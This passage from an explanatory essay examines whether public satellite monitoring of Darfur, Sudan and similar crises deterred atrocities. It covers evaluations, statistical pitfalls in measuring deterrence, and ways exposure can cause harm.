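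Amnesty later claimed that the project had deterred attacks, arguing that the watched villages were spared while neighboring ones were hit. But iRevolutions' *Will Using ‘Live’ Satellite Imagery to Prevent War in the Sudan Actually Work?* (2010) points out that at least two of the original 12 villages had been removed from the website after reported attacks. Removing attacked villages makes the watched villages look safer than they were.

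Even a perfect record would have been weak evidence with so few villages. If each village had a 10 percent chance of being attacked in a year, independently of the others, the probability that all 12 would escape by luck would be:

0.9¹² ≈ 0.28, or 28 percent

A later attack also showed that public attention did not guarantee protection. Eyes on Darfur had listed the Negeha region of South Darfur as "at-risk," and in December 2010 attackers reportedly burned the villages of Negeha and Jaghara, displacing more than 7,000 people. Analysts compared images from December 2005, January 2010 and December 2010 and found 819 damaged structures in the region (Amnesty International USA, 2017). Some of that damage may predate the December attack, because the first image was taken five years earlier.

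Grant Gordon, a political scientist, designed a study to test whether Eyes on Darfur had reduced violence. The study was part of his project *Monitoring Conflict to Deter Violence*, which also included research on global trends and on how monitoring affects the decisions of Congolese soldiers. The project summary published by its funder, ACLS, does not give the study's result or explain how Gordon compared the villages.

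One common method for such a comparison is difference in differences:

effect = change in attacks on watched villages − change in attacks on comparison villages

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the yearly attack rate falls from 20 to 10 percent in watched villages and from 20 to 8 percent in similar unwatched ones. The estimated effect of monitoring is −10 − (−12) = +2 percentage points. Attacks fell less in the watched villages than in the unwatched ones, so the data would not support deterrence.

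The method works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without monitoring. Amnesty chose its villages because they were in danger, so they might have suffered more attacks than their neighbors even if the website had no effect. Attackers might also have moved from watched villages to neighboring ones, which would also fit Amnesty's claim that neighboring villages were hit while watched ones were spared. In that case, monitoring would have moved the violence without reducing it.

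At first, researchers also knew only roughly which year each village had burned, so for 2007 they couldn't tell whether a village had burned before or after the website opened in June. A study for the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015) used Landsat images to date burnings between 2002 and 2008 to periods as short as two weeks. Evaluators could use these dates to compare about five years before the project with its first year and a half.

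### What campaigners concluded

Amnesty's own evaluators were more cautious about deterrence than Amnesty had been in its early claims. Nelson and Hernandez-Moreno (2011), in *Technology for Human Rights*, reviewed 15 pilot projects, including the work in Darfur, and interviewed 31 people. Most interviewees thought satellite images could not deter abuses but helped in demanding accountability.

Sri Lanka was one of the strongest cases. Nelson and Hernandez-Moreno say that satellite analysis, lobbying, media pressure and public campaigns helped free the 300,000 civilians. Amnesty's British section had struggled to interest the media until it had the images. The US State Department used the analysis in a report on war crimes, and news organizations later cited American pressure as a cause of the Sri Lankan government's action. If that account is right, the images worked mainly by getting a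 powerful third party to act. In Chad, staff thought that the images and local activists had helped stop forced evictions from one threatened area. The evaluators acknowledged that they could not easily separate the effect of the technology from that of the rest of the campaigns.

The Satellite Sentinel Project, which the actor George Clooney cofounded in December 2010, tried to warn people faster and to prevent a return to war between Sudan and the soon-to-be-independent South Sudan. In the podcast *Grave Oversight*, a participant describes the question behind the project: "If they knew we were watching, would they not attack?" A team at Harvard analyzed new images within 24 hours, and the project released reports at about 7 a.m. East African time so that people in danger might hear them.

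While the project was running, its director of operations, Nathaniel Raymond, said there was "clear evidence that we've complicated the decision chain" (Times Higher Education, *'Anti-genocide paparazzi' monitor Sudanese conflict*). But after reviewing their first 18 months, Raymond, Davies and colleagues wrote in *While We Watched* (2013) that the evidence did not show the project had changed the consequences for armed groups or policymakers as they had hoped. This admission is more convincing because they had reason to want the project to succeed.

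They gave several possible reasons for the project's limited influence. Clooney and the Enough Project, the advocacy group that published the findings, openly campaigned against Sudan's government, so the analysis looked biased. Governments also had better satellites and secret sources, and the team couldn't know whether these agreed with its reports. The project had collected evidence of possible mass graves at Kadugli while killings were reportedly continuing. The International Criminal Court and the US Congress cited its work, but no government took timely or robust action. The Enough Project itself wrote that neither documentation nor early warnings could "stop the violence for good."

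Sudan returned to civil war in April 2023, and researchers were soon monitoring it again. Raymond's team, now at Yale, worked with the US State Department, according to The Record's *Click Here podcast, Episode 73, tracking atrocities with satellites*. Wilkins reports in *‘Open source’ investigators use satellites to identify burned Darfur villages* that investigators counted 72 villages burned in Darfur in April 2024, the most in any month of the war up to then. *Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2025), which proposes software to find fires faster, reports that the war has displaced more than 12 million people and that attacks rose after the war began. Public monitoring did not end the attacks. It may have prevented some, but nobody knows how many villages would have burned without it.

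### Why the effect is hard to measure

Deterrence is hard to study because a state that decides against an act leaves nothing to photograph. Suppose that 100 governments consider a secret violation and 60 drop the idea because they expect satellites to reveal it. Researchers then expose the other 40, and four stop. Exposure appears to have worked in 10 percent of the known cases, although exposure or the expectation of it changed the decisions of 64 of the 100 governments.

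The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. Open-source researchers find activities that leave visible signs, and they tend to search where they already suspect something. Government disclosures may be biased in a different way. If Carnegie and Carson are right, officials prefer to reveal violations they think they can reverse, so a study based on official disclosures would overstate how well publicity works in other cases.

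Governments often get secret intelligence at about the same time as public findings, or earlier. The US government had probably known about China's silo fields before students found them, so a change in American policy afterward could have come from classified reports. To separate the effect of publicity from that of secret intelligence, a historian would need internal records showing what officials knew before publication and whether the publicity changed their plans.

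Future monitoring projects could produce better evidence by choosing at random which places to watch. If 24 villages faced similar danger and a project could watch only 12, it could pick them by lottery. Researchers could then compare the two groups without worrying that the watched villages had been in more danger from the start. They would still need to check whether attacks had shifted from one village to another, and 24 villages would be too few to detect a small effect.

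### When exposure does harm

Publicity can make a crisis harder to contain. In a 2019 interview with E-International Relations, Austin Carson explains that countries sometimes conceal each other's covert military action to keep a war limited. Leaders can respond quietly to the action or ignore it while it stays secret, but voters may demand retaliation once a satellite image is on the news.

Secrecy can help leaders start a war. In 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell used satellite images at the UN to argue that Iraq had banned weapons, which it turned out not to have. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that governments and opposition groups can exploit such images to justify intervention. When independent analysts have images of the same places, they can check part of the argument.

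Images may also help an attacker choose targets. Amnesty International's *Using artificial intelligence to scale up human rights research* (2020) warned that a map of destroyed and intact villages could be "incredibly harmful in the wrong hands," since it would show which communities were left to attack. Local militias might already know this, but a complete map could help a commander who didn't. Raymond and colleagues faced this problem every time they published, because the armed groups they were watching could read the reports.

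Researchers can reduce this risk by delaying publication or leaving out exact positions. A delay works well for troops on the move, as the debate over images of American bases in the Gulf showed, but it does little for a village, which can't move. A late warning can also lose its value. The people under threat and the people threatening them may need the same information at the same time, and publishing it on a public website makes it available to both.

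States can also learn from exposure what to hide, as Russia's phone law suggests. Analysts can keep some of their methods private, but that makes their conclusions harder for other researchers to check. Concealment can also create new clues, like the blank tiles on Baidu's maps. And it may slow down a government that never considers stopping, since the government may have to bury power lines, move equipment at night or limit what its own soldiers can do.
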